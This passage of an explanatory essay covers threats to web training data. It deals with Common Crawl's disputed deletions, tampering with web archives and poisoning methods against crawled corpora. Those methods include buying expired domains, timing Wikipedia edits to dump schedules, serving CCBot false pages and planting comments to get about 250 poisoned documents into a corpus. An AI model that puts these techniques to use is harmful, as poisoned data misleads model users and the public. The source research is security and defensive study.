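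An investigation by Alex Reisner, published in *The Atlantic* on 4 November 2025, contradicted these assurances. According to PPC Land, Reisner found large numbers of articles by the *Times*, the Danish publishers and others still in the files. The storage system logs when each file last changed, and no content file appeared to have changed since 2016. Common Crawl has regularly added new files since then, so this presumably means nobody had rewritten a file after publishing it.

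Reisner also tested the search tool on Common Crawl's website. It returned "no captures" for nytimes.com in every release from 2013 to 2022, although most of those releases contained *Times* articles. It gave similarly wrong results for more than 1,000 other domains, most of them publishers'. At least one publisher had used the tool and concluded that its articles were gone. When Reisner told the *Times* about the articles still in the files, a spokesperson replied that the company understood Common Crawl had deleted most of them and was still working on the rest.

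Common Crawl's executive director replied the same day in *Setting the Record Straight* (Skrenta, 2025), denying that the organisation had lied to publishers. He wrote that it could not edit WARC files after publication "without breaking their integrity". Instead, it filters the affected addresses out of later crawls and blocks access to them through its public tools and indices.

Also on 4 November, the BREIN Foundation, a Dutch anti-piracy organisation, announced the removal of more than two million Dutch news articles from Common Crawl. Trade publications disagreed about whether the removal was finished. Piracy Monitor's *Netherlands* reported that Common Crawl "is removing" the articles, while Creative Industries News' *Common Crawl removes over two million news articles from its database* reported that it "has removed" them. Piracy Monitor mentions no check of the stored files. If Common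 Crawl rewrote files for BREIN, their modification dates should show it, and an outsider could repeat Reisner's check.

On 29 April 2026 the News Media Alliance, an American trade body, wrote to Skrenta in *Unauthorized Use of Content for AI Purposes* (2026). It asked Common Crawl to delete articles promptly on request and to forbid the use of its archive for AI. The Alliance complained that some of its members had sent removal requests more than two and a half years earlier without result. Twenty publishers, including CNN, NBC and USA Today, joined the opt-out effort with the letter, according to Bloomberg Law's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026).

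In June a second trade body, Digital Content Next, sent Common Crawl a cease-and-desist letter. Its members include the Associated Press, Bloomberg and NPR, according to Search Engine Land. Tobitt (2026) reported in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* that the trade body's lawyers wrote that Common Crawl had sometimes confirmed it was complying, then later claimed that the cost of solving technical problems prevented it from doing so. The lawyers were considering whether such statements amounted to fraudulent or negligent misrepresentation. Skrenta declined to comment on the letter.

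Common Crawl does not appear to have announced a completed removal since then. The titles and summaries of its blog posts up to the October 2026 release cover new crawls, tools and conferences.

| Point in dispute | Publishers and *The Atlantic* | Common Crawl |
|---|---|---|
| Is the old text gone? | Articles remain, in files that appear unchanged since 2016 | It starts removal promptly but never claimed that the work was instantaneous or complete |
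| Can it delete text? | Its own terms of use reserve the right to remove any content at any time | Editing a published file would break the file's integrity |
| What does "no captures" mean? | The result misled at least one publisher | It reflects how the index is generated, not what is stored |
| What does the opt-out registry do? | It does not tell users to leave the listed text alone | It alerts users who did not know about the legal requests |
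| Do AI companies have influence? | Donors tied to AI companies or data brokers gave over 60% of donations in 2024 | Such gifts meet a small fraction of its needs, and no donor controls what it removes |

The two sides largely agree about the files. Reisner found the articles still there, as they would be if Common Crawl cannot edit a file after publication. The dispute is over what Common Crawl told publishers. Skrenta describes hiding old captures and skipping the pages in future, but the lawyer's letter of December 2024 described removal from "the data archive" and gave a percentage. It is hard to see how half of the Danish articles could have left the archive if no file had changed. The percentages may have counted addresses hidden from the index, but few publishers would have understood them that way. Skrenta did not answer Reisner's question about where the percentages came from.

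Deleting a page from a WARC file is possible but takes a lot of work. Each file is a long series of records, and an index lists the file, starting position and length of every capture. Removing one record shifts all the records after it, so Common Crawl would have to write a new file and correct the index.

A release now has 100,000 WARC files with roughly 21,000 pages in each. If the 16 million Times records were scattered at random over 100 such releases, or 10 million files, the average file would hold 1.6 of them, and about 80% of the files (1 − e^(−1.6)) would hold at least one. To delete them, Common Crawl would have to rewrite about eight million files of nearly a gigabyte each, or some seven petabytes. The true number could be much lower if pages from the same site tend to be stored in the same files. Deleting a small newspaper's 1,000 pages from a release would mean rewriting at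 most 1% of that release's files. Skrenta's argument about cost is therefore much stronger for the *New York Times* than for the *Courier*.

Hiding captures in the index also does little to give publishers what they want. Developers who download whole files still receive the articles, because their programs do not need the search tool. People who look up single pages lose access instead, such as a reporter checking an old version of an article or a publisher checking whether its text is there. They can no longer conclude from an empty result that Common Crawl never captured the page.

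### Corpora that keep the text

Even if Common Crawl rewrote every file, the corpora that others had already made from those files would stay the same. Users downloaded C4 from Hugging Face almost 200,000 times in July and August 2024, according to the Rights Alliance. Probably fewer people than that have a copy, because one user may download a dataset many times. PPC Land reports that more than 50 training datasets besides C4, FineWeb and DCLM are derived from Common Crawl.

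Common Crawl itself keeps news text in several places. It hosts some of the derived training datasets, including one for the chipmaker Nvidia. Since 2016 it has also published a separate crawl of news sites, with new files every day, and in April 2026 it began putting copies of some crawl data on Hugging Face. A thorough deletion would have to cover all of these as well as the monthly releases.

The opt-out registry comes closest to passing deletions on to users of the data. Common Crawl (2025) began publishing it in September 2025 because many of those users did not know about the legal requests. By June 2026 the News Media Alliance's entry alone covered more than 900 news sites, according to Tobitt. Developers can leave out the listed sites when building a new corpus, but the alliance complains in its letter that the registry contains no instruction to do so. Filtering by site would also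 miss articles reprinted on other sites.

Rights holders have sometimes persuaded the host of a dataset to withdraw it. The Danish Rights Alliance did this in 2023 with Books3, a collection of up to 200,000 books that developers had used for training. The withdrawal stopped new downloads from that host but could not remove copies people had already downloaded.

In a few cases, the model itself has been taken offline. BREIN had the Dutch language model GEITje-7B removed, and a second Dutch model a week later. The second model's creator had trained it on many billions of tokens of Dutch literature, news and textbooks. BREIN had no list of the works, but thought it highly unlikely that so much text could all be free of copyright. Anyone could download and run the second model before its removal, so copies may still be in use.

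## Altering what a web archive shows

A reader who looks for a deleted page will at least notice that it is missing, but has no such warning when a snapshot has been altered. Readers use web archives because they expect them to keep pages as they were, and the archives encourage that expectation. *The Power to Never Be Wrong* (Kirchner, Tsoukaladelis and colleagues, 2025) reports that Perma.cc, which a Harvard library lab runs, has the slogan "Websites change. Perma links don't".

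Suppose the Wayback Machine captures the *Courier*'s report in March 2021, and a reader who opens the snapshot in 2026 finds a false headline. Somebody with access to the archive's systems may have edited the stored copy. Or the *Courier*'s server may have recognised the archive's crawler in 2021 and sent it a different article than it sent readers. Or the stored copy may be accurate but load a script from another site whenever someone opens it, and that site's current owner may be using the script to rewrite the headline. The false headline could end up in a training corpus if it is in the stored copy, but usually not if it appears only during replay.

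### An archive that edited its own snapshots

The site archive.today, also found at addresses such as archive.is and archive.ph, saves pages at its users' request. Its operator is anonymous. In 2023 the blogger Jani Patokallio described how the site worked and tried to find out who ran it. Patokallio says that archive.today began attacking his blog on 11 January 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Archive Today allegedly leads bizarre DDoS campaign against security blogger*. The site's CAPTCHA contained a hidden script that made each visitor's browser request the blog every 300 milliseconds, or about 200 times a minute, while the page was open, as heise online's *Archive.today* reports. Enough visitors at once can overload a site this way, which is the aim of a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack.

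The attack mattered to Wikipedia because its editors link to archived copies when a source disappears from the live web. English Wikipedia had about 695,000 links to archive.today on 400,000 pages, according to Tom's Hardware's *Wikipedia officially blacklists all links to Archive Today over bizarre DDOS attack* (2026). Editors opened a formal discussion on 7 February, according to *English Wikipedia deprecates archive.today after DDoS against blog, altered content* (Mitchsavl, 2026), an article in Wikipedia's community newspaper. Some editors did not want to send readers to a site that misused their browsers. The main objection to dropping the site was that many sources survived nowhere else. Several editors discussed copying the archived pages, without their scripts, to Wikipedia's own platform.

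On 18 February, editors found evidence that archive.today had also changed some of its snapshots. *The Disintegration Loops* (Nelson, 2026) examines one of them, a copy of a 2012 blog post that the archive captured in May 2021. The page's comment box contained the words "Comment as:" followed by a name, presumably that of the account the archive had used to visit the page. Nelson uses "Nora" in place of the original name, which Mitchsavl describes as an alias of the site's operator. In the altered version, the name was Jani Patokallio, but the archive later changed it back.

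Editors could still prove the change because one of them had saved the altered page in Megalodon, a Japanese archive, though it displayed the page so badly that Nelson had to search the code for the name. Another editor saved a page of Google results in a third archive, Ghost Archive, as evidence that archive.today had restored the old name. These saved pages are good evidence that the snapshot changed, but they don't show who changed it. The site's operator is much more likely to have done it than an intruder, because the new name belonged to a person whose blog the site was already attacking.

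The purpose is less clear. *Hundreds of thousands of links*, from heise online, reports evidence that the operator wanted to discredit Patokallio, but Nelson is not sure what the edit could have achieved and thinks it was probably just petty.

The English Wikipedia discussion closed on 20 February with a consensus to stop using archive.today, remove the existing links and eventually blacklist the site. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that 15% of the links were irreplaceable, which would be about 104,000. French Wikipedia also blacklisted the site, but an administrator refused to block it across all Wikimedia projects because too many projects used it and English Wikipedia's decision did not bind them.

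One editor later asked how anyone could know that archive.today had tampered with snapshots beyond this case. Nobody has shown that it tampered widely, and the known edits concern one person's name. But archive.today had captured the page almost five years before the edit, and editors noticed the change only because they were already investigating the site. An edit to an obscure page about some other dispute could easily have gone unnoticed.

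Nelson calls this the first known case of a major web archive deliberately and maliciously altering its contents. Researchers had expected something like this. WS-DL's *Difficulties in timestamping archived web pages* (2017) illustrated the risk with a private archive called "Michael's Evil Wayback", which captured a NASA page on carbon dioxide levels in July 2017. By October, the copy's content had changed.

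Intruders are a risk even when an archive's operator is honest. In October 2024, attackers stole 31 million login records from the Internet Archive and defaced its home page. Kirchner and colleagues mention the break-in but do not report any altered snapshots.

### Old snapshots that load new content

An outsider may be able to change what an archive's readers see without breaking into the archive. *Rewriting History* (Lerner, Kohno and Roesner) demonstrated this on the Wayback Machine in 2017. A web page usually consists of many files, including images, scripts and frames that display material from other sites. To replay a page, the Wayback Machine rewrites the addresses in the page's code so that the browser requests all these files from the archive. The researchers found three weaknesses in this process and developed four attacks.

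The simplest attack uses addresses that the archive fails to rewrite because a script assembles them while the page loads. The browser then fetches the file from the live web, and whoever now owns the domain controls the file's contents. The researchers found a Reuters page from September 2011 that requested a script from a domain nobody owned in March 2017. They bought the domain and replaced a headline and a picture for everyone who opened the snapshot. After confirming that the attack worked, they disabled it and bought the other unowned domains that would have allowed the same attack. If the *Courier*'s page had included a weather widget from a company that later closed, the dye works might have been able to buy the company's domain and change the headline on the archived page.

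The second attack uses frames. On the live web, a browser stops an advertisement in a frame from changing the page around it, because the two come from different sites. During replay, both come from the archive, so this protection no longer works. An advertiser could include code that does nothing on the live page but changes the snapshot. The advertiser would have to choose the change before the archive captured the page. In the third attack, a variant of the second, the code instead fetches a file from the advertiser's own server, so the advertiser can decide years later what to change.

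The fourth attack fills a gap in the archive. When the archive has no copy of a file from the date of the snapshot, it uses the copy closest in time, however distant. If it has never saved the file, the owner of the file's address can publish a malicious version and ask the archive to save it. A script from 2017 could then run in a snapshot from 2000, and the archive would keep using that script because any later copy would be even further from 2000. This attack does add a file to the archive, but only as a separate item with its true date.

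*Measuring and Improving Security and Privacy on the Web* (Lerner, 2017), a doctoral dissertation that includes the study, reports that 74% of snapshots of the 500 most popular websites over 20 years had a weakness that could give someone complete control over what readers saw. The figure was 65% for a sample of the million most popular sites. The researchers also checked snapshots cited in 991 legal documents, including court decisions and appeal briefs, and found 37 domains whose snapshots someone could have controlled completely.

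These figures measure exposure, not actual attacks. The researchers knew of no one who had exploited the weaknesses, and in most cases only the owner of a particular domain could have done so. A large advertising company might have been able to alter many snapshots, but a company like the dye works would have needed luck to find a suitable domain for sale.

The Internet Archive responded quickly. It added a content security policy, which tells browsers where a page may load files from, to stop snapshots from loading files from the live web. It also began showing readers how the capture dates of a page's files compare with the snapshot's date, which helps experts spot a script from the wrong year. The 2017 percentages therefore no longer describe the Wayback Machine.

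### Publishers who prepare their own pages

Most of the weaknesses that Lerner and colleagues measured arose by accident. Kirchner and colleagues instead considered publishers who deliberately build their pages to mislead archives, and described two kinds of adversary. An evasive adversary prevents an archive from making a faithful copy, by blocking its crawler or serving it different content from what readers get. An anachronistic adversary allows the capture but keeps the ability to change the snapshot afterwards. Publishers might want this because a snapshot can show that they quietly rewrote an article or withdrew a claim.

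The researchers set up websites on ten domains and asked each of eight archives to save at least 195 pages from them. Every page had a new, unguessable address, so the first visitor was almost certainly the archive's crawler. The researchers recorded how the crawlers connected, then tested their attacks on pages they controlled.

| Technique | Archives open to it, of eight |
|---|---|
| Recognise the crawler by its network address and send it a different page | 7 |
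| Recognise it by technical details of its encrypted connection and send it a different page | 8 |
| Include a script that runs only in the archive's copy | 8 |
| Put false text in the code and use a script to correct it on the live page | 1 |
| Make the snapshot load new content from the live web | 7 |
| Make the snapshot load a later capture from the same archive | 5 |

A publisher's own security policy can block a script on the live page. Archives discard that policy because it would interfere with replay, so the script runs only in the snapshot. Another trick, which shows false text in the snapshot, worked only on FreezePage, an archive that disables a page's scripts without running them first.

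Sending the crawler a different page is harder to detect than the other techniques, because the saved code contains no trace of the version that readers saw. It was also fairly easy to do. The Wayback Machine's crawlers used 19 network addresses, all on the Internet Archive's own network. The crawlers of archive.today used at least 47 addresses on 27 networks, which made them hard to recognise by address, but a site could still recognise them by their encrypted connections.

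A publisher could combine the techniques by blocking the archives it can't manipulate, so that readers have to use the ones it can manipulate. Publishers who only want to stay out of these archives can't rely on robots.txt, because the eight archives either did not request the file or ignored it. That result covers only pages saved on request, so it does not show how the Internet Archive's regular crawls treat robots.txt.

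Archive.today was the only archive whose snapshots publishers could not change after capture, because it keeps a page's final appearance and removes all code that can run. The study came out four months before Wikipedia's editors found the altered snapshots. Removing scripts prevents the publisher from changing a snapshot, but the archive's operator can still change it.

Kirchner and colleagues contacted the eight archives in April 2025, and all but Megalodon replied. By the end of the month, Perma.cc had changed its software to stop snapshots from loading live content, but it considered the problem of publishers deceiving its crawler "hard to avoid". The Internet Archive and archive.today acknowledged the findings and discussed possible remedies, though the paper reports no completed fix at either. Megalodon had begun blocking scripts in its normal view of snapshots early in 2025, but they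 still ran in an alternative view.

Some of the remaining problems have known solutions. An archive can apply its security policy to every page on its own site, since gaps in coverage allowed several of the attacks. It can also give new snapshots unpredictable addresses. Sending crawlers from many networks would make them harder to deceive, but it would cost more, and archive.today's experience suggests that it would not be enough.

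### Comparing the replay with the stored file

The reader who found a false headline in the *Courier* snapshot could start by comparing what the browser displays with what the archive has stored. Many archives offer a "raw" version of a snapshot, without rewritten addresses or the archive's own banner. If the raw version has the correct headline, something changed the page during replay. If the raw version also has the false headline, the reader could look for an independent copy, such as one in a Common Crawl release from the same month.

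The two copies may differ for an innocent reason. The *Courier* may have changed the headline between the two visits, or its server may send different versions to different countries. If neither explanation holds, either somebody edited the archive's file or the server sent one of the crawlers a false page. A digest that somebody else recorded soon after the capture could help show which happened, because a file edited later would no longer match it, but a page that was already false when the crawler received it would still match. Two copies that agree are reassuring, unless the publisher sent both crawlers the same false page.

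In practice, outsiders often cannot make this comparison. Nelson (2018) warned in a talk on web archives that raw versions can still contain modifications. Archives rarely share their WARC files, although Nelson calls sharing them the gold standard for verification. He also thinks that archive.today may not keep the original files and probably stores only its own heavily transformed version of each page. In that case, anyone who doubts a snapshot needs a copy of the page from elsewhere to compare it with.

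Replay can also change without tampering. Nelson shows a Perma.cc snapshot that looked different in 2026 than it did in 2019. He attributes the difference to improvements in the replay software and is confident that the stored files had not changed. Anyone trying to prove whether an archive altered a page therefore needs a dated record of the replay itself.

Archives are bad at making such records of one another. In 2018 Nelson saved a tweet in the Wayback Machine. In 2019 he saved that copy in archive.today, the archive.today copy in Perma.cc, and the Perma.cc copy in the Wayback Machine. Each step lost information, and the final copy contained little of the original. Screenshots are the usual alternative, but they are easy to fake.

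The proof of archive.today's tampering has a similar weakness, because Megalodon and Ghost Archive were both among the services a publisher could deceive. But the publisher of the copied page was archive.today, which had no reason to fabricate evidence against itself.

### Which changes reach a training corpus

The two groups of researchers tested what people see when they open a snapshot, but did not test training corpora. The table is therefore an inference from how crawlers and extraction programs work. It assumes that a developer extracts text from stored files without running scripts, as people who build corpora from Common Crawl generally do.

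| What happened | Stored page | Extracted text |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody edited the archive's stored copy | False | False |
| The server sent the crawler a different page | False from the start | False |
| The page's code was false and a script corrected it for readers | False from the start | False |
| A script changes the snapshot during replay | Accurate | Accurate |
| The snapshot loads later content during replay | Accurate | Accurate |

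The Reuters demonstration belongs in the last row. It changed the headline for every visitor to the Wayback Machine, but a corpus made from the archive's files, as *HPLT 3.0* partly is, would have contained the original headline. The false text could enter the corpus if a developer collected snapshots by opening them in a browser, which would run the scripts.

An edit to a stored file would reach any corpus later built from it. The operator of archive.today probably could not influence many models this way, because the large open corpora come from Common Crawl and, less often, the Internet Archive. Someone who controlled either organisation's files could influence many more. But earlier corpora and downloaded copies would still contain the original text, so anyone who compared them with the edited file could discover the change.

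Publishers could probably deceive Common Crawl's crawler more easily than they could deceive the eight archives. The crawler identifies itself as CCBot, so a server could send it different text without examining its network addresses or encrypted connections.

For example, the dye works could show its customers and the environment ministry an ordinary company page while serving CCBot a page that says an inquiry cleared it of the leak. If the claim were public, a reporter might read it and check. Showing it only to the crawler lets the company reach models without the people who know the facts noticing. The method only works on a publisher's own site, so the dye works could not use it to change the *Courier*'s report.

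Deduplication rules might strengthen the effect. *Olmo 3*'s corpus keeps only the latest of several near-duplicate pages, so if a publisher altered a few sentences in the version it sent to CCBot, that version could replace accurate copies from earlier releases. FineWeb would probably keep both versions.

False text that a script corrects may also work better against Common Crawl than against web archives. It fooled only one of the eight archives, because the others run a page's scripts during capture or replay. Common Crawl runs no scripts, so it would store the false version, and most extraction programs would pass it on. Auditors could look for such pages by running the scripts on a sample and comparing the results with the stored code. Ordinary sites also use scripts to change their text, so they would have to examine the differences by hand.

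Archives can also lead training crawlers to a page. Perma.cc publishes a list of newly archived addresses. In the week after Kirchner and colleagues saved their pages there, the pages received 2,759 requests from visitors other than the archive, or about 14 per page. Most came from two crawlers, including ByteDance's Bytespider, which collects training data for language models. These crawlers fetched the live pages rather than the snapshots, so the publisher could have sent them anything. The four archives without a public search function attracted no such visits. The study doesn't show whether ByteDance kept the text. Still, anyone with a Perma.cc account can get a page onto this list without the links from other sites that a page needs to rank well with Common Crawl.

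### People who rely on a false snapshot

A change that appears only during replay can still reach a model if a person believes it and writes it down. Suppose a Wikipedia editor reads the altered snapshot of the *Courier*'s report and adds a sentence to the article on Aldmere saying that the newspaper withdrew its accusation. That sentence could then appear in the next crawl release and on the many sites that copy Wikipedia. An extraction program would treat it like any other sentence in the article. If the archive later restored the snapshot, the Wikipedia article would still contain the false sentence until someone corrected it separately.

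No published study appears to have measured how often people alter what a web archive shows, and the known cases give little reason to think it has happened often. Hardly anyone would cite the name in a comment box, and Lerner and colleagues disabled their Reuters headline after testing it. The risk is greatest where a snapshot is the only surviving source and people treat it as proof. Lawyers use snapshots to prove what a website contained on a given date, and the courts' decisions then circulate as authoritative texts.

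Removing links to an untrustworthy archive can also remove accurate information. English Wikipedia's editors can replace a link to archive.today with the original page, a copy in another archive or a source that needs no archive, such as a printed newspaper. For the estimated 15% of links that they cannot replace, they have to choose between keeping a copy they no longer trust and leaving a statement that readers cannot check. If they delete the statement, later crawls of Wikipedia will not include it, even if the archived copy was accurate.

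## Inserting text before a page is copied

The dye works can choose what its own server sends to a crawler, but not what the *Courier*'s server sends. An outsider has to be able to add false text to somebody else's page, and the text has to stay there until a crawler or an archive copies it. Researchers have measured three ways to attempt this: buying a domain that its owner has let expire, editing Wikipedia, and commenting under other people's articles.

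### Buying expired domains

Most early research on poisoning assumed that an attacker could get material into a training set and studied the effects. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, by Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023; published by a security conference in 2024), examined whether an attacker could get it there. It described two attacks, one on collections of images and one on Wikipedia.

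Many image collections store the web addresses of images, not the images themselves. LAION-400M, released in 2021, lists about 400 million addresses with a caption for each. Anyone training a model on it must download the images from the original sites, sometimes years after the list was compiled. If a domain has expired in the meantime, someone else can buy it and put a different image at the old address. This is called split-view poisoning, because the makers of the list and its later users see different things at the same address.

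In August 2022, 0.71% of the images in LAION-400M were on expired domains. At July 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the collection, or about 40,000 images, for no more than $60 a year, and $1,000 would have bought control of at least 0.05%. Older collections were more exposed. In PubFig, a set of celebrity faces from 2010, 6.48% of the images were on expired domains. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day of its release an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000.

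The attack affects only people who download the images after the domain changes hands. To count them, the researchers bought six expired domains for each of ten collections and recorded the requests. They counted a download only if one network address requested at least 90% of a collection's images on their domains and those images made up at least half of that address's requests. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. Their server answered every image request with an error message. In a talk about the work, *Poisoning web-scale training datasets is practical*, Carlini said that anyone who had recently downloaded one of the collections had trusted Carlini not to poison them.

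The researchers also tested the effects of such an attack on their own copy of LAION-400M. For each target picture, they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the collection, and trained an image-recognition model. In 60% of cases, the model gave the target picture the wrong label the researchers had chosen. In a second test, a filter that used the model to detect indecent images flagged 90% of the harmless target pictures.

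They found no sign that anyone had carried out the attack. They looked for domains that had changed owners and now served different images. They found one case in an older collection, a domain dealer who answered every request with an advertisement, and none in LAION-400M. However, they could check only a few thousand of the more than four million LAION-400M domains where at least one image had changed.

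Common Crawl does not have this weakness, because it distributes the stored pages themselves. But an expired domain can still affect later releases. If the *Courier* closed and the dye works bought its domain, the next crawl could collect whatever the dye works published there. Links from other sites would probably keep the domain's rank high for some time. Older releases would still contain the newspaper's original report, under the same address as the new owner's text.

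After Carlini and colleagues contacted the makers of all ten collections, six collections began to include a digest of each image, so that users can discard any image that has changed. The researchers also added an option to check digests to the most popular download program. Most of the images this check discards have changed for innocent reasons. Of 3.3 million images in a collection from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the original file exactly. LAION-400M's makers therefore left the check optional. Three datasets released after the first version of the paper did not include digests.

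The conference's reviewers objected that the attack reveals no new flaw, because it works only where a standard protection is missing. The researchers replied that every large dataset of the previous decade had lacked that protection. Both points are fair. The weakness was old, and the useful finding was how cheaply someone could have exploited it.

### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

Developers who want Wikipedia's text usually download one of its official snapshots, known as dumps, instead of crawling the site. Anyone can edit most Wikipedia articles, and volunteers undo most vandalism quickly. But if the snapshot program copies an article before a volunteer undoes the vandalism, the false text stays in that snapshot permanently, as Carlini noted in his talk. The researchers use the term "frontrunning" for an edit timed to be copied before it is undone.

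In 2022 the timing was easy to predict. English Wikipedia's snapshots began on the 1st and 20th of each month and took nearly a day. Several programs ran in parallel, and each worked through its share of the articles in numerical order at a steady speed. Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, published live statistics on their progress. The time at which the next snapshot would reach an article was therefore roughly

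start of the new snapshot + (time the last snapshot reached the article − start of the last snapshot).

If the last snapshot began at midnight and reached the article on Aldmere at 07:10, the next one, starting at 01:00, would reach it at about 08:10.

The snapshots did not record when the program copied each article, so Carlini and colleagues worked it out from Wikipedia's public list of edits. The program must have copied an article after the last edit that appears in the snapshot and before the first edit that does not. That interval was often several days long, but the researchers narrowed it using edits to neighbouring articles, which the program copied just before or just after. Their estimates of past copying times were off by at most 27 minutes on average, and most of their predictions for the next snapshot were within about half an hour of the actual time.

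The researchers then estimated how long a bad edit would last, without vandalising any articles themselves. They examined edits made from January 2021 to June 2022 and measured how long volunteers had taken to undo the ones they rejected. About 32% of the rejected edits had lasted more than an hour.

An edit can fail because the program has already copied the article, or because a volunteer undoes the edit before the program copies it. The researchers combined the two risks for every article to find the best moment to edit. On cautious assumptions, 6.5% of the edits would have entered the snapshot. This is far below 32% because they counted an edit as too late if it came after the earliest possible copying time, and assumed volunteers could undo it until the latest possible one.

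The 6.5% figure is best read as the average chance that a single well-timed edit would enter the snapshot. Somebody who made 15 such edits could expect about one to get in, and more if they chose neglected articles or repeated an edit after a volunteer had undone it. The figure does not mean that somebody could have falsified 6.5% of Wikipedia. That would have required editing every article within a day, and the site's limits on editing speed and its bans would have stopped the attempt almost at once.

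Smaller Wikipedias were often easier targets. In 22 of the 35 other languages the researchers analyzed, a larger share of edits would have survived than in English. The shares ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Snapshots of small Wikipedias take less time and change little from month to month, so their timing is easier to predict. Training data in these languages also tends to rely more on Wikipedia. The multilingual version of BERT, an early language model from Google, learned entirely from the 104 largest Wikipedias.

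Wikimedia acknowledged the problem before the paper came out, but the paper records no change to the snapshots in response. Wikimedia has since stopped producing them on the 1st and 20th of each month, according to a notice on Wikimedia Phabricator, the foundation's public task tracker. Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikimedia Downloads* now describes the old text snapshots as deprecated and offers a new kind of export beside them. The plan for the new system, in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML*, gives reliability as a reason for the change. The timings from 2022 are therefore probably useless to an attacker today, but nobody appears to have published a test of whether the new exports are harder to predict.

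### False history that nobody removed

The timing of an edit does not matter if nobody notices that it is false. Between 2010 and 2022, a Chinese woman writing as Zhemao created 206 articles on Chinese Wikipedia and contributed to hundreds more, according to Sixth Tone's *She Spent a Decade Writing Fake Russian History. Wikipedia Just Noticed*. The articles contained several million words of invented history, most of it about medieval Russia. One described a large silver mine at Kashin, a real town, where supposedly 30,000 slaves and 10,000 freedmen had worked. Moscow and the neighbouring state of Tver had supposedly fought over the mine for most of two centuries.

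Zhemao claimed to have a degree in Russian history and used at least four accounts that vouched for one another. Yifan, a fantasy novelist, discovered the hoax while looking for ideas. Yifan noticed that Russian Wikipedia had shorter articles on the same events or none at all, and that a footnote about medieval mining cited a paper on automated mining in the 21st century. By 17 June 2022, volunteers had deleted most of the false articles and undone Zhemao's changes to other articles.

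If Chinese Wikipedia's snapshots also came out twice a month, an article that stayed up from mid-2012 to mid-2022 would be in about 240 of them. A developer who trained on a snapshot from March 2022 would have included nearly all the fabrications still online, most of which were gone by March 2023. One of Zhemao's articles, about the Soviet deportation of Chinese people, also spread through translations on the English, Arabic and Russian Wikipedias, and it had earned Chinese Wikipedia's award for its best work. The official notice about the deletions warned that false information might have reached other platforms.

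A report that the Wikimedia Foundation published in June 2021 found that a group of administrators with radical right-wing views had in effect controlled Croatian Wikipedia from 2011 to 2020. These administrators were responsible for removing falsehoods, but they wrote falsehoods themselves. The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas* lists examples from the report. One article stated that Hitler attacked Poland after the Poles had committed genocide against Germans. Another described a wartime concentration camp as a labour camp. The group also tried to add its own political theories to hundreds of articles.

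Editors had been complaining since about 2007, according to *Croatian Wikipedia* (Smallbones, 2021), an article in Wikipedia's community newspaper. In November 2020, after a formal discussion, editors banned the leading administrator, known as Kubura, from all Wikimedia projects. Kubura had used false accounts to sway discussions and elections. The report traces part of the problem to 2003, when separate Croatian, Bosnian and Serbian Wikipedias began to split off from a shared Serbo-Croatian one. This left each site with fewer editors and a narrower range of views. The foundation's head of trust and safety told Smallbones that the foundation had not adequately understood the risks of such a split.

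A delay before each snapshot, which Carlini and colleagues propose as a defence against frontrunning, would not have helped in either case, because Zhemao's inventions went unchallenged for years and Kubura's group could overrule anyone who objected. Both cases were deliberate deception, but nothing suggests that the writers were thinking of language models. Zhemao explained in an apology that most of the articles filled gaps left by the first few inventions, and the Croatian administrators were writing for Croatian readers.

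### How many planted comments reach a corpus

Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in the *Olmo 3* corpus, so Graf and colleagues looked for a way to place text across ordinary websites. They chose readers' comments. Their method, which they call HALFLIFE, estimates the chance that a page in the crawl will carry a planted comment into the finished corpus:

P(included) = P(the page has comments) × P(extraction keeps the comment) × P(the page passes the filters)

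= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

The paper's introduction gives a success rate of 0.15%, but the measured factors multiply to 0.13%. An attacker would have to try n/0.0013 pages to get n poisoned documents into a corpus. The paper's example is 250 documents, because Alexandra Souly and colleagues had found that this number could plant a hidden behaviour in a model. Getting 250 documents in would take about 186,000 pages at the unrounded rate.

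| Step | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Pages tried | | 186,000 |
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% | 6,324 |
| Extraction keeps the comment | 71.9% | 4,547 |
| The page passes the rules on length, symbols, repetition and blocked addresses | 28.8% | 1,310 |
| The page passes the English filter | 40.4% | 529 |
| The page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | 249 |

Most of the 186,000 pages have nowhere to comment, so the attacker would post only about 6,300 comments, a modest number for an automated program. But the calculation starts from pages Common Crawl has already captured. An attacker who chose pages in advance would waste some comments on pages the crawler did not visit or had already visited.

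The first factor, the 3.4% of pages with comment sections, is the least certain. It comes from searching the pages' code for signs of comment software. A separate table in the paper lists 372,883 comment pages from 100 WARC files, broken down by software. A hundred files hold roughly 2.1 million pages, so the table implies a share of about 18%. The paper does not explain the difference, though the table may use a looser definition of a comment section. If 18% were correct and the other rates stayed the same, a planted comment could enter the corpus from about five times as many pages.

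A page with a comment section may also not accept comments from strangers. In the table, 84,429 of the 372,883 pages (23%) let visitors post without an account. If an attacker could use only those pages, and the same proportion held for the main sample, 250 documents would require about 820,000 pages instead of 186,000.

The researchers posted nothing on real sites, so they did not test whether a site's owner would leave the comment in place. They showed on a private copy of WordPress, the software behind 85% of the comment pages, that a posted comment appears in the page's code and survives extraction. The main simulation replaced existing comments, which had already got past any spam filters and moderators, with question-and-answer pairs averaging 37.5 words. The estimate therefore depends on every site accepting the planted comments too. If nine sites in ten deleted them before the crawler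 arrived, the attacker would need about 63,000 comments instead of 6,300.

Extraction removed 28% of the planted comments, presumably because the program mistook them for menus or other clutter. The later filters keep or remove whole pages. The language filter's pass rate of 40.4% is close to English's share of Common Crawl, so this step mostly removes pages in other languages. For English pages alone, the chance of inclusion would be roughly two and a half times as high. A filter for duplicate documents removed none of the planted comments, since each was on a different page. *Olmo 3* also describes a step that removes repeated passages, which might catch one comment pasted under thousands of articles. HALFLIFE does not appear to include this step.

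Because the filters judge whole pages, the wording of a comment seems to matter little. One comment that passed every filter claimed that gravity does not exist in Australia. The researchers also had GPT-4.1 rewrite comments over several rounds, telling it each time which ones had passed, but the pass rate did not significantly improve.

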